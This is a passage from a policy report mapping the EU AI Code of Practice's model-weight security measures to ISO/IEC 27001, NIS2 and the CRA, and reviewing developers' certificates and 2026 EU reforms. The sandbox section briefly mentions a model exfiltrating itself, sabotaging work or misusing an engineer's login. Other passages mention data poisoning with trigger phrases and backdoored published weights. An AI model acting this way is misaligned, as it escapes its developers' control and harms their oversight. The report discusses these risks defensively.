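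"Matched" means that a company applying both texts to its model weights would do most of what the Code asks. "Partly" means that the two texts together leave out something important. "Unmatched" means that a company could apply both without doing anything comparable. Every rating assumes that the company has included the weights in the scope of its security system and adopted the ISO control. The ratings are judgements, not an official mapping, and another reader might move a few rows by one step.

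| Appendix 4 of the Code | ISO/IEC 27002:2022 control | Regulation 2024/2690, annex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(1) Keep intruders off the network | 5.15–5.18, 8.5, 8.20, 8.22 | 6.7, 6.8, 11 | Matched |
| 4.1(2) Filter suspicious emails | 8.7 | 6.7, 6.9 | Matched |
| 4.1(3) Set rules for removable media | 7.10 | 12.3 | Matched |
| 4.1(4) Install updates regularly | 8.8 | 6.6 | Matched |
| 4.2(1) Register every place that stores weights | 5.9 | 12.4 | Partly: an inventory need not list each copy |
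| 4.2(2) Control copying to unmanaged devices and raise alerts | 8.12, 8.16 | 3.2, 11 | Partly: the regulation requires monitoring, but not this alert |
| 4.2(3) Encrypt weights in storage and transport | 8.24 | 9 | Partly: the company chooses the strength and where to keep keys |
| 4.2(4) Decrypt weights only into temporary memory | 5.10, 8.24 | 9 | Partly: neither limits where decrypted data may go |
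| 4.2(5) Use confidential computing | None | None | Unmatched |
| 4.2(6) Restrict and inspect physical sites | 7.1, 7.2, 7.4 | 13.3 | Matched |
| 4.3(1) Authorise only necessary people and software | 5.15, 5.18, 8.3 | 11 | Matched, though the Code adds a check every six months |
| 4.3(2) Review software that can reach the weights | 8.28, 8.29 | 6.2, 6.5 | Matched |
| 4.3(3) Harden interfaces, for example by limiting output | 8.12 | 3.2, 6.7 | Partly: neither asks for output limits |
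| 4.3(4) Limit the number of people with direct access | 8.2 | 11.3 | Matched |
| 4.4(1) Check the backgrounds of staff and contractors | 6.1 | 10.2 | Matched |
| 4.4(2) Train staff to recognise insider threats | 6.3, 6.8 | 8.1, 8.2 | Partly: general security training may omit insiders |
| 4.4(3) Put sandboxes around models | None | None | Unmatched |
| 4.4(4) Check training data for tampering | General controls on data integrity | General controls on data integrity | Partly: these protect data after collection |
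| 4.5(1) Get external security reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate | 5.35 | 2.3 | Partly: the reviewer may be internal |
| 4.5(2) Carry out frequent red-teaming | 8.8, 8.29 | 6.5 | Partly: tests need not imitate a real attacker |
| 4.5(3) Pay outsiders who find flaws | 8.8 | 6.10 | Partly: the ISO text suggests this, the regulation does not |
| 4.5(4) Test the integrity of staff | None | None | Unmatched |
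| 4.5(5) Give outsiders a secure way to report problems | 8.8 | 3.3, 6.10 | Matched |
| 4.5(6) Install tools that detect intrusions | 8.16 | 3.2 | Matched |
| 4.5(7) Have a team respond to alerts | 5.24–5.26 | 3.5 | Matched |

Twelve rows are matched, ten partly matched and three unmatched. All four general measures in Appendix 4.1 are matched, but only one of the six on protecting stored weights is, and it concerns locked doors and visitors. A company with good ordinary security would have most of the foundation for complying with the Code but would still have to build much of the protection specific to the weights.

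### Six measures that ordinary security may miss

An ISO/IEC 27001 inventory can be correct without recording where each copy of a model is stored. It might list "training cluster storage" as one item, with a named owner, even if the cluster contains hundreds of saved versions of a model. If an engineer copies one to a test server that is already listed, the inventory may not need to change, but the Code would require the company to record the new location. Without that record, the company cannot tell whether it has deleted every copy or which machines to examine after a break-in.

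Confidential computing protects a model's weights while a computer is using them. Encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. With confidential computing, the processor keeps part of the memory encrypted and off limits even to the administrator. In a step called attestation, the chip can also produce a signed record of the software running inside that protected memory. The company's key server checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the software is an approved version.

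Neither ISO/IEC 27002 nor the NIS2 regulation calls for this. The Code requires it only "as appropriate", and earlier drafts had similar qualifiers, "once available and practical" in the second and "if feasible" in the third. A provider whose older chips cannot do it may have a good case for a substitute, but one building a new data centre would find it harder to justify the omission.

Output limits slow the theft of model weights. The 100-billion-weight model from earlier examples takes up 200 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in under three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second (1,600 gigabits ÷ 10 = 160 seconds). If the system holding the weights could send out only one megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 56 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. A careful company might use the ISO/IEC 27002 control on preventing data leaks to justify such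 a limit, but it could also satisfy the control with software that scans outgoing emails for confidential documents.

A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the network. Companies already use sandboxes to examine suspicious files. The Code applies the idea to a company's own models because its definition of an insider includes an AI model that copies itself out of the company's systems or sabotages work. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added models to the insider measure to account for a model going rogue inside the company that built it.

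ISO/IEC 27002 and the NIS2 regulation both cover separating networks, but here the company is also protecting itself against its own model. If a risk assessment listed criminals, careless staff and failed disks but not the model, nobody would have a reason to stop the model from using an engineer's login during a coding test.

**Tampered training data.** A company can use ordinary controls to show that nobody has altered a data set since it was stored, but not to detect misleading text that an attacker put on a web page before the company downloaded it. To meet the Code's objective, the company would also need to search the data for suspicious patterns, such as a rare phrase that always appears next to the same instruction. No such search can be complete, and the Code calls only for a check for "indications" of tampering.

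**Integrity tests.** The Code does not explain what periodic integrity testing of staff involves. In police anti-corruption work, the term usually means a staged temptation, so an AI company might have somebody pose as a recruiter and offer a researcher money for access. Background checks, which ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2 both cover, look at a person's past and would miss an employee who ran into debt after the check. Employment and privacy law in some EU countries may restrict integrity tests. A company that cannot run them would need a substitute, such as requiring a colleague's approval before anyone exports model weights.

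### What the Code leaves to the other rules

NIS2 lists supply chain security among its ten measures, and ISO/IEC 27002 has several controls on suppliers and cloud services. Appendix 4 of the Code has no separate objective on suppliers, although many providers train their models on rented servers. A provider could try to meet its Security Goal without a formal supplier programme, but it would struggle to show that a cloud company's administrators cannot access the model weights.

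Appendix 4 also does not cover restoring a service after a fire or an attack. That makes sense for rules on theft and sabotage, since losing a model harms its owner more than the public. A company that also falls under NIS2 would do best with a single set of controls based on ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIS2 regulation, with additions for the 13 rows that are not fully matched.

The Code also gives customers little information about a provider's security. The AI Office sees the Model Report, with redactions allowed only for national security reasons, but signatories publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this limited disclosure because it reduces outside scrutiny. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. A bank that buys access to a model will therefore probably keep asking for an ISO certificate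 or a SOC 2 report.

### Can a company accept the risk of theft?

In the earlier example, a manager could accept the risk of theft under ISO/IEC 27001 because isolating the training cluster would cost the company more than it saved. Under the Code, the company would not have met its Security Goal if the defined group of ten professionals could copy the weights from the cluster, however much isolation cost.

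The company could argue that its defences were good enough without isolation. The Code describes the attackers but sets no minimum for how often a defence must stop them, so stopping nine such groups in ten might or might not count as protection. A red team with the specified time and budget would provide the best evidence, but its failure would not prove that another group would also fail.

Commitment 6 also leaves some room for self-assessment. It aims to keep systemic risks acceptable, but according to CSET, providers decide what level is acceptable. They have to define their criteria in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the criteria just before a launch. They also assess harm to society, not just to the company. Both improve on the ISO approach, but a provider with a high tolerance for risk could still set lenient criteria. The minimum attacker is the main safeguard against that.

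### Do the different tests of acceptable risk conflict?

One objection to having several regimes is that each uses a different test, so the same unprotected server could pass one and fail another. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a risk must meet the company's own criteria. Under NIS2, measures must be proportionate in view of their cost and the harm to society. Under the Code, systemic risk must be acceptable and the Security Goal must be met.

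But a company may be stricter than these rules require. It can write into its ISO risk criteria that no manager may accept a risk to model weights unless the company meets the Security Goal. ISO/IEC 27001 supports this, because it requires the company to take legal requirements into account. The auditor would then check the company against the stricter criterion, which would make the certificate somewhat better evidence for the AI Office.

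The main burden is duplicate paperwork. The Code lets signatories refer in a Model Report to information they have already given the AI Office, but it has no equivalent provision for files held by a national NIS2 authority. A signatory can submit the same documents to the AI Office, with an explanation of how they relate to the Security Goal.

### Does open release cause a conflict with the CRA?

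The second supposed conflict arises when a company publishes a model's weights. The security duty under Commitment 6 then ends, while the CRA may begin to apply if the download counts as a commercial software product.

A company can comply with both the Code and the CRA without difficulty, because the Code requires the weights to be kept secret before release and the CRA would protect users afterwards. If a company releases a small version of a model and keeps a more capable one for itself, it must still secure the more capable one.

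There is a gap, however, if an attacker breaks into the download site and replaces the published weights with a version that inserts hidden flaws into the code it writes. Commitment 6 no longer covers the published version. The CRA's main requirements do not apply until December 2027, and they may never apply to a bare file of weights or to free open-source software. NIS2 would help only if the company running the site fell under it. An ISO/IEC 27001 system could cover the site only if the company chose to include it.

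A provider can close most of this gap with little effort by publishing a digital signature with the weights, which lets users check that their download matches the provider's release. The AI Office might also expect a similar measure under Article 55 itself, which doesn't state that the duty to protect a model ends when its weights become public.

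## August 2025 onwards: What AI developers have offered as proof of security

Most of the large AI developers that signed the Code's security chapter hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or both. Their customers asked for these documents, so the published scopes mainly list products and cloud services. OpenAI's list of certified products, for example, does not include model training or the storage of unreleased weights. OpenAI still cites the certificate in its summary of how it follows the Code.

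### Who signed and who did not

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same security commitments as the others but must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

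According to the European Commission, providers may sign the security chapter even if they have no systemic-risk model and no plans to build one. Several of the 21 companies on the list are small developers that probably signed on this basis.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign the code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and their names were still missing in September.

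These companies have the same duty under Article 55 if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market, but they must use the "alternative adequate means" described earlier. They also forgo the legal certainty that signatories gain, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that Bertuzzi expected for signatories. A non-signatory may be tempted to rely more heavily on its certificates because it has no Code to point to, but a certificate contains the same information whoever submits it.

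### Which certificates they hold

OpenAI publishes the most detail. According to its *Security & privacy* page, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management systems behind the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight business products and places six of them, including the coding assistant Codex, within the scope of ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers the ISO certificate to anyone and the latest SOC 2 report to customers with an account. That report covers July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap after the period covered by the previous report.

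This scope closely resembles that of the hypothetical company in the earlier example, which certified its customer API platform but not its training cluster. It probably covers the copies of the weights used to serve customers. OpenAI may also use the same login system and monitoring tools for training, in which case auditors have already tested some of the relevant controls. The published scope doesn't show whether it does, so the AI Office would have to ask.

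An innocent explanation for the narrow scope is that it covers what customers ask about. A law firm that sends contracts to the API wants to know whether strangers can read them and has little reason to ask about unreleased models.

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 management system has a wider scope, which expressly covers its consumer and business "products and models". However, that standard sets no minimum level of protection for weights, so this certificate provides less evidence than the narrower one about whether somebody could steal the models.

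Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and invites readers to request the documents. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* page does much the same. xAI's *Security* page claims only SOC 2 Type 2 compliance and reserves the details for customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), part of a public registry, also includes a questionnaire with xAI's yes-or-no answers about the security of its chatbot Grok. Companies complete such questionnaires themselves, and no auditor has to check the answers.

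The big cloud companies have much broader certificates. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft covers Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, along with their development, operations and infrastructure. It expired on 17 June 2026. Google's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate runs until May 2027, according to a related health-data certificate from the auditor EY CertifyPoint (2025). Google Cloud lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 for Gemini for Google Cloud, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page also lists Workspace and the Gemini app as certified under that standard. Amazon's cloud division announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers.

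| Developer | Certificates and reports | Published scope | Model training and unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 Type 2 | Named business products; for ISO/IEC 42001, products and models | No entry in the product list |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 Types 1 and 2 | Commercial products; full documents on request | Not stated |
| Google | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 | Cloud services; for ISO/IEC 42001, also Workspace and the Gemini app | Not stated |
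| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 27001 (copy expired June 2026) | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services | Azure infrastructure included; weights not specifically mentioned |
| Mistral | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 Type 2 | On request | Not stated |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Under a confidentiality agreement | Not stated |

A cloud provider's certificate can help with the part of Article 55 that concerns physical infrastructure. If a developer trains its model on rented Azure servers, Microsoft's certificate is evidence that strangers cannot walk into the data centre and that Microsoft controls its own administrators' access. It does not cover which of the developer's engineers can log in to the rented machines and download the weights. If the developer's own certificate covers only its API, neither certificate covers that access.

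### What the safety frameworks cite as evidence

AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they judge whether a model is dangerous and what protections it then needs. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. The document serves both as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires.

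The security section describes a programme "aligned with" ISO/IEC 27001 and three related standards and "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations". It lists model weights and training data among the protected assets. Under "Security assurance", it lists ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 audits, red teaming, penetration tests and vulnerability scans among the assessments that validate the company's controls.

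The framework doesn't claim that the ISO auditor examined the protection of unreleased weights, though a reader could easily conclude that the auditor did. A company can align its whole security programme with a standard and have only part of it certified, and for OpenAI, the published scope of its certificate names products. The certificate is fair evidence that the company runs a working security process, but weak evidence about the training cluster unless OpenAI can show the AI Office that the audited controls also operate there.

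The penetration tests and red teaming could be much stronger evidence, but the framework doesn't give their results or say whether the testers tried to reach the weights or how much time they had. It also doesn't describe the attackers that OpenAI's security must withstand, although the Code requires developers to do so in a Security Goal, and it names no RAND level. It mentions the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST as an influence on OpenAI's approach to safety, but cites none of NIST's catalogues of security controls. The AI Office receives a fuller version of the framework, so OpenAI may have set out its Security Goal there.

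The public summary is more useful on individual measures, and its headings closely follow Appendix 4 of the Code. OpenAI encrypts weights, requires more than one person's approval for access, limits the rate of access through interfaces and screens its staff. It also runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. Sandboxing is one of the three Code measures with no match in ISO/IEC 27002 or the NIS2 regulation. The framework doesn't mention the other two, which are confidential computing and integrity tests for staff, but it describes its list as incomplete.

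OpenAI's framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU, while a US company is responsible under the Californian law. The AI Office should check which companies and sites each of OpenAI's certificates covers. A certificate for the Dublin office alone would prove very little about the security of the weights if the Irish company relies on a US affiliate to store them.

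Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers the protection of model weights and is used to comply with the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for what it considers best practice.

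Anthropic's transparency hub, updated in July 2026, describes certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and gives ISO/IEC 42001 as the example. This description is generous, because the standard gives auditors no way to judge whether Anthropic has set its danger thresholds in the right place. They can confirm only that the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it. On security, the hub refers to independent assessors and to "two-party controls" on models, which normally means that one person cannot gain access alone.

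Anthropic has been more specific than OpenAI about which attackers it aims to protect against. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 for the weights of Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The Code's Security Goal must cover insiders and has no such exception, so a company that fully met Anthropic's standard might still have more to do under the Code.

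*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes this list of attackers, argues that the company falls short of its own standard. Outsiders can't easily check this because the evidence about how well the controls work is private. But naming attackers at least lets critics ask something specific, such as whether a corporate spy could get in, whereas "aligned with ISO 27001" gives them almost nothing to test. Anthropic later revised the policy, in February 2026.

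Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 cites RAND's scale in recommending security for models with particular dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also uses RAND's levels in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code. The template suggests that developers reach RAND level 3 before building a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. METR warns that the suggested protections may not be enough. Still, the template shows that RAND's levels remain a practical way to write a Security Goal, even though the final Code made them optional.

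These documents go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared the Code's security commitment with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Within about a year, Anthropic had revised the policy used in that comparison, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had added separate frameworks for regulators.

### How company practice compared with the draft Code

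Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. For each measure in the safety and security part of the Code's third draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages describing something similar. These documents included safety frameworks and model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most measures.

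This weakens the complaint that the experts had invented requirements no company could meet. But the result covers all 16 commitments, from risk assessment to security, so it doesn't show that five companies had adopted most of the security measures. The method also relies on what companies write. A sentence about encrypting weights counts as a precedent whether the company encrypts every copy or only some, and a company that protects its weights well but publishes little would seem to lag behind. Stelling and colleagues state that they did not assess legal compliance.

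The report appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code replaced the draft it had used. The security text changed considerably between the two versions, so a repeat of the study would need to check for each measure in Appendix 4 and for a stated Security Goal. It would also have better material, because OpenAI now has a public document written for the Code, and the AI Office has been able to demand evidence since August 2026.

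### What security incidents reveal about certificates

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a web analytics supplier, including the names and email addresses of some API customers. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the period of the breach, so customers can read how the accountants tested OpenAI's oversight of suppliers. The breach is poor evidence about the security of model weights, because an analytics company has no reason to hold them.

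Anthropic's incidents are more relevant to the Code. They happened during controlled tests of its models' capabilities, and Anthropic did not regard them as conventional cyberattacks or data breaches. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company found weaknesses in its operational security and in the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they act as intended. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, strengthened its testing systems and set new requirements for organisations running high-risk tests. Captain Compliance sells compliance services and presents the case as a lesson for its customers, but the changes it describes are specific.

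An ISO/IEC 27001 audit could easily miss this kind of problem, because a company's risk assessment may not list its own models as a threat. The incidents therefore point more to a gap in what certification covers than to a badly performed audit. The Code's sandbox requirement addresses the problem directly.

Anthropic's certificate is not necessarily worthless, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to correct failures in its management system and deal with their causes, and a company that does so can keep its certificate. The AI Office may learn more from the record of what happened after a failure than from the certificate. It could ask when staff noticed the problem, which controls failed and whether anybody has tested the replacements. OpenAI has also linked an article on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to its governance framework, according to ConductAtlas'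 *Change record* (2026).

Counting incidents wouldn't show whether certificates prevent them, because nearly all the leading developers hold a certificate or an audit report, which leaves no good comparison group. The sample is also too small, since seven developers observed for two years give only 14 company-years. Even if each developer had a 19% chance of having its weights stolen every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no thefts in that time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that companies notice every theft, which is optimistic.

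### No published position from the AI Office

The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly whether it will accept certificates as evidence that a developer meets the Code's security commitment. The obvious place to discuss this is the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and the signatories set up so they would apply the Code consistently.

The Safety and Security chapter was on the agenda of the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, mentions no discussion of certificates in its summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office explained how providers can use data on a model's use after release to assess its risks. It warned that providers should loosen their approach in response to a competitor's unsafe release only in exceptional circumstances and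 with safeguards. A provider that wanted to relax its security because a competitor had done so could expect a similar answer.

Until the AI Office takes a position, signatories have an incentive to submit the certificates they already hold and wait for questions. The taskforce could make those certificates more useful by agreeing on a standard scope description that expressly includes model training, saved versions and every place where a developer stores its weights. Developers could ask their auditors to use this description at the next recertification, so that the AI Office would at least know the audit had covered those systems.

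## November 2025 onwards: Changes to EU law and new AI security standards

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the first of several changes to the EU's digital laws, partly so that companies would not have to report the same incident several times. By December 2026, only the amendments to the AI Act had become law, and they did not change the model security duty. The pending proposals could make NIS2 easier to comply with, but none appears to make a certificate or an incident report under another law count towards Article 55 of the AI Act.

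### One entry point for incident reports

An "omnibus" is a single law that amends several others. The Digital Omnibus would create one channel for reports that companies now send to different authorities. In the Commission's version, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run a single portal for the whole EU. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* lists the laws the portal would cover:

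- NIS2;
- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law;
- DORA, for financial companies;
- the directive on the resilience of critical entities (CER), such as power suppliers;
- the eIDAS regulation on digital identity.

The AI Act is not on the list. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". The Commission plans to add some rules later, but those that Slaughter and May mention concern electricity and aviation.

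The portal would also simplify reporting less than its name suggests. Under the Commission's proposal, companies would still have to report the same NIS2 incidents, with the same information and by the same deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. ENISA would forward each report to the national authority that receives it today.

A smaller change may be more useful to AI developers. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let a manufacturer's report of a severe incident under the CRA also count as its NIS2 report if it contained the information that NIS2 requires. The Council represents the member states' governments, and the EU normally needs both its agreement and Parliament's to pass a law.

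Suppose an attacker breaks into the servers behind a developer's chatbot app and copies the model weights and 10,000 customers' prompts. The developer may have to report this under NIS2, the GDPR, the CRA and the AI Act. With the change in the June draft, the CRA report could also count as the NIS2 report, so the developer would file three reports instead of four. If the attacker had instead taken the weights from the training cluster, which the CRA usually doesn't cover, the change would not reduce the number of reports.

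### Why governments prefer national portals

The member states did not want a single EU portal. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands worked out a shared position on the portal, according to Germany's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). The June draft replaced it with national entry points, which each country could fit to its existing authorities. ENISA would run only an information website, which would direct companies to the right national entry point but could not accept or store incident reports.

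The June draft also gave the Commission six months after the law's entry into force to compare the definitions, thresholds, deadlines and forms under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, eIDAS and CER. ENISA would then write guidelines for aligning them more closely. The draft also left the AI Act out of this exercise, so even the longer-term work would keep the AI Office's reports separate.

Governments had planned to agree their position at the end of June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech technology association that welcomed the delay. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the agreed position keeps the preference for national entry points.

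Negotiations between the Council and Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP, its largest political group. The paper comes from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that wants the package to go further. With the talks paused, a provider should plan on reporting through the existing channels for now.

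The choice between national portals and an EU portal matters less to most AI developers than the political dispute suggests. A US lab with its main establishment in Ireland already reports NIS2 incidents in its cloud and search services only to Ireland. CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, argues that supervision under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR mostly depends on where a company is established, so an EU portal would mainly help a limited number of companies, normally from outside the EU. CENTR also worries about the resilience of a central system, which is reasonable because a database of recent break-ins, some still unresolved, would attract attackers.

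### Should the entry point cover the AI Act?

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for an entry point that also covers the CRA and the AI Act. This would save work for the technology companies that DIGITALEUROPE represents. The argument is convincing when model weights are stolen, because the AI Office and the national authorities would ask many of the same questions, such as when the attacker got in and whether the company has shut them out.

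It is less convincing for other AI incidents. A provider may have to tell the AI Office that its model helped somebody cause serious harm, even though nobody broke into any system. A form about servers and network traffic would be of little use for such a report. A shared portal could have different questions for each kind of incident, but the June draft did not assign anyone to design them.

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry finds the EU's simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far, objecting to weaker privacy rules and to the delays in the AI Act. A shared reporting form would not by itself lower anybody's protection, so it should be easier to agree on than the rest of the package. But it is in the same bill as the changes on personal data and cookies, so it has to wait for agreement on those.

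### The AI Act amendments of 2026

The Commission put its changes to the AI Act in a separate bill, which moved much faster. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council met on 6 May 2026, and member states' representatives confirmed the compromise a week later (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (Council of the EU, *Adoption of the legislative act*, 2026), and the Council approved the bill on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The bill became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment described earlier.

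The compromise text justified the changes partly by citing delays in standards, national authorities and conformity assessment. These delays help to explain why legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for models. Makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards, whereas model providers already had the Code and a supervisor in the AI Office.

A company that makes both a systemic-risk model and a high-risk system now has different deadlines for securing them. The AI Office can already enforce the security duty for a new model. If the company builds a recruitment program on that model, the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 do not apply to the program until December 2027. The company should not wait until then to secure the program, because its servers may hold a copy of the model's weights, which the company must already protect under Article 55.

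According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the Commission also wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. One authority would then see the security files for both the recruitment program and its model. The provider could explain its access controls once, though it would still have to meet two sets of requirements.

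### A certificate for the whole organisation

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the law behind EU cybersecurity certificates (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*). Current certificates cover products, services and processes. The new law would add certificates for an organisation's "cyber posture", meaning its overall level of security.

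A posture certificate could create a presumption of conformity with NIS2 and other relevant EU laws, according to JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*. None of the other proposals comes as close to giving a company-wide certificate legal effect across the EU. Belgium already gives suitable ISO/IEC 27001 certificates a similar effect, but only under its own NIS2 law. Linklaters expects the new certificate to cut costs for companies that work in several member states (*EU to revamp cyber legislation*).

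The certificates would generally be voluntary, but a second proposal, to amend NIS2, would let member states require them from certain essential and important entities. A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* adds that a certificate would not exempt its holder from NIS2. This is compatible with a presumption of conformity, because an authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that the company's security has failed.

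A presumption under Article 55 of the AI Act is much less likely. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* quotes the Commission as mentioning NIS2 "and other EU legislation", which could include the AI Act. But the AI Act's clause on EU cybersecurity certificates, Article 42(2), covers only high-risk systems. Legislators would probably have to amend Article 55, or write an explicit link to it into the new law, before a posture certificate could create a presumption for models.

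The certificate could still become better evidence than ISO/IEC 27001. Schemes under the 2019 Act can have several assurance levels, and the "high" level is meant to protect against skilled and well-resourced attackers. If a posture scheme included such a level and required testers to attack the company's systems, the certificate would help to show who could steal the weights, which an ISO audit does not establish. This would depend on the certificate's scope. A scheme that let a company certify a sales office and leave out its training cluster would have the same main weakness as the ISO certificate.

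AI developers will have to wait for any of this. The bills had no timetable when Freshfields published *EU cybersecurity package*, and neither appears to have become law by December 2026. After adoption, the Commission would have to request a scheme, which ENISA would normally have 12 months to draft. The Commission would then have to adopt the scheme, and certification bodies would have to prepare for it. The first EU scheme, the EUCC, took about four and a half years from the Commission's request in 2019 to adoption in January 2024. Even at twice that speed, a posture scheme requested in mid-2027 would not be adopted until late 2029.

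### The NIS2 amendments do not add AI developers

The proposed amendments would extend NIS2 to digital wallet providers, operators of undersea infrastructure such as cables, and infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. They would also clarify which electricity, hydrogen, healthcare and chemical companies are covered. A&O Shearman's list of the main changes does not include AI developers, so a developer would still fall under NIS2 only through another activity, such as running a cloud service or search engine.

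There is a case for adding developers of advanced AI models to NIS2. The directive already covers couriers and food producers, and a theft of model weights could do more damage than a one-day interruption to parcel deliveries. Adding developers would also bring in duties that Article 55 lacks, such as making the board responsible for security. But a national authority and the AI Office would then both supervise the same training cluster, which is the sort of overlap the Commission is trying to reduce. Amending Article 55 would be a tidier way to add a missing duty.

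Some of the proposed changes would help developers that NIS2 already covers. The European Commission's *Directive Proposal for simplification measures and alignment with the Cybersecurity Act* (2026) aims to simplify the rules on which country supervises a company, and to give ENISA a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of cross-border companies. This could matter to the US lab in the earlier example, whose supervisor might be in Ireland or Germany. Linklaters also points to future guidelines for standard security questionnaires, which could let a developer with hundreds of business customers answer one set of questions instead of hundreds.

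### The Action Plan of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, the Commission published an action plan for dealing with AI that can find and exploit security flaws. The plan is a policy statement, so it creates no duties for providers. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes it as mostly recommendations and reports that the EU relies on negotiated access to US models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its hacking ability.

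The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* could nevertheless affect how providers protect their models. Under the plan, the Commission will build up Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market. It will also work with ENISA on a blueprint for giving organisations secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, and set up a platform where hospitals, banks and other critical organisations can test AI tools safely.

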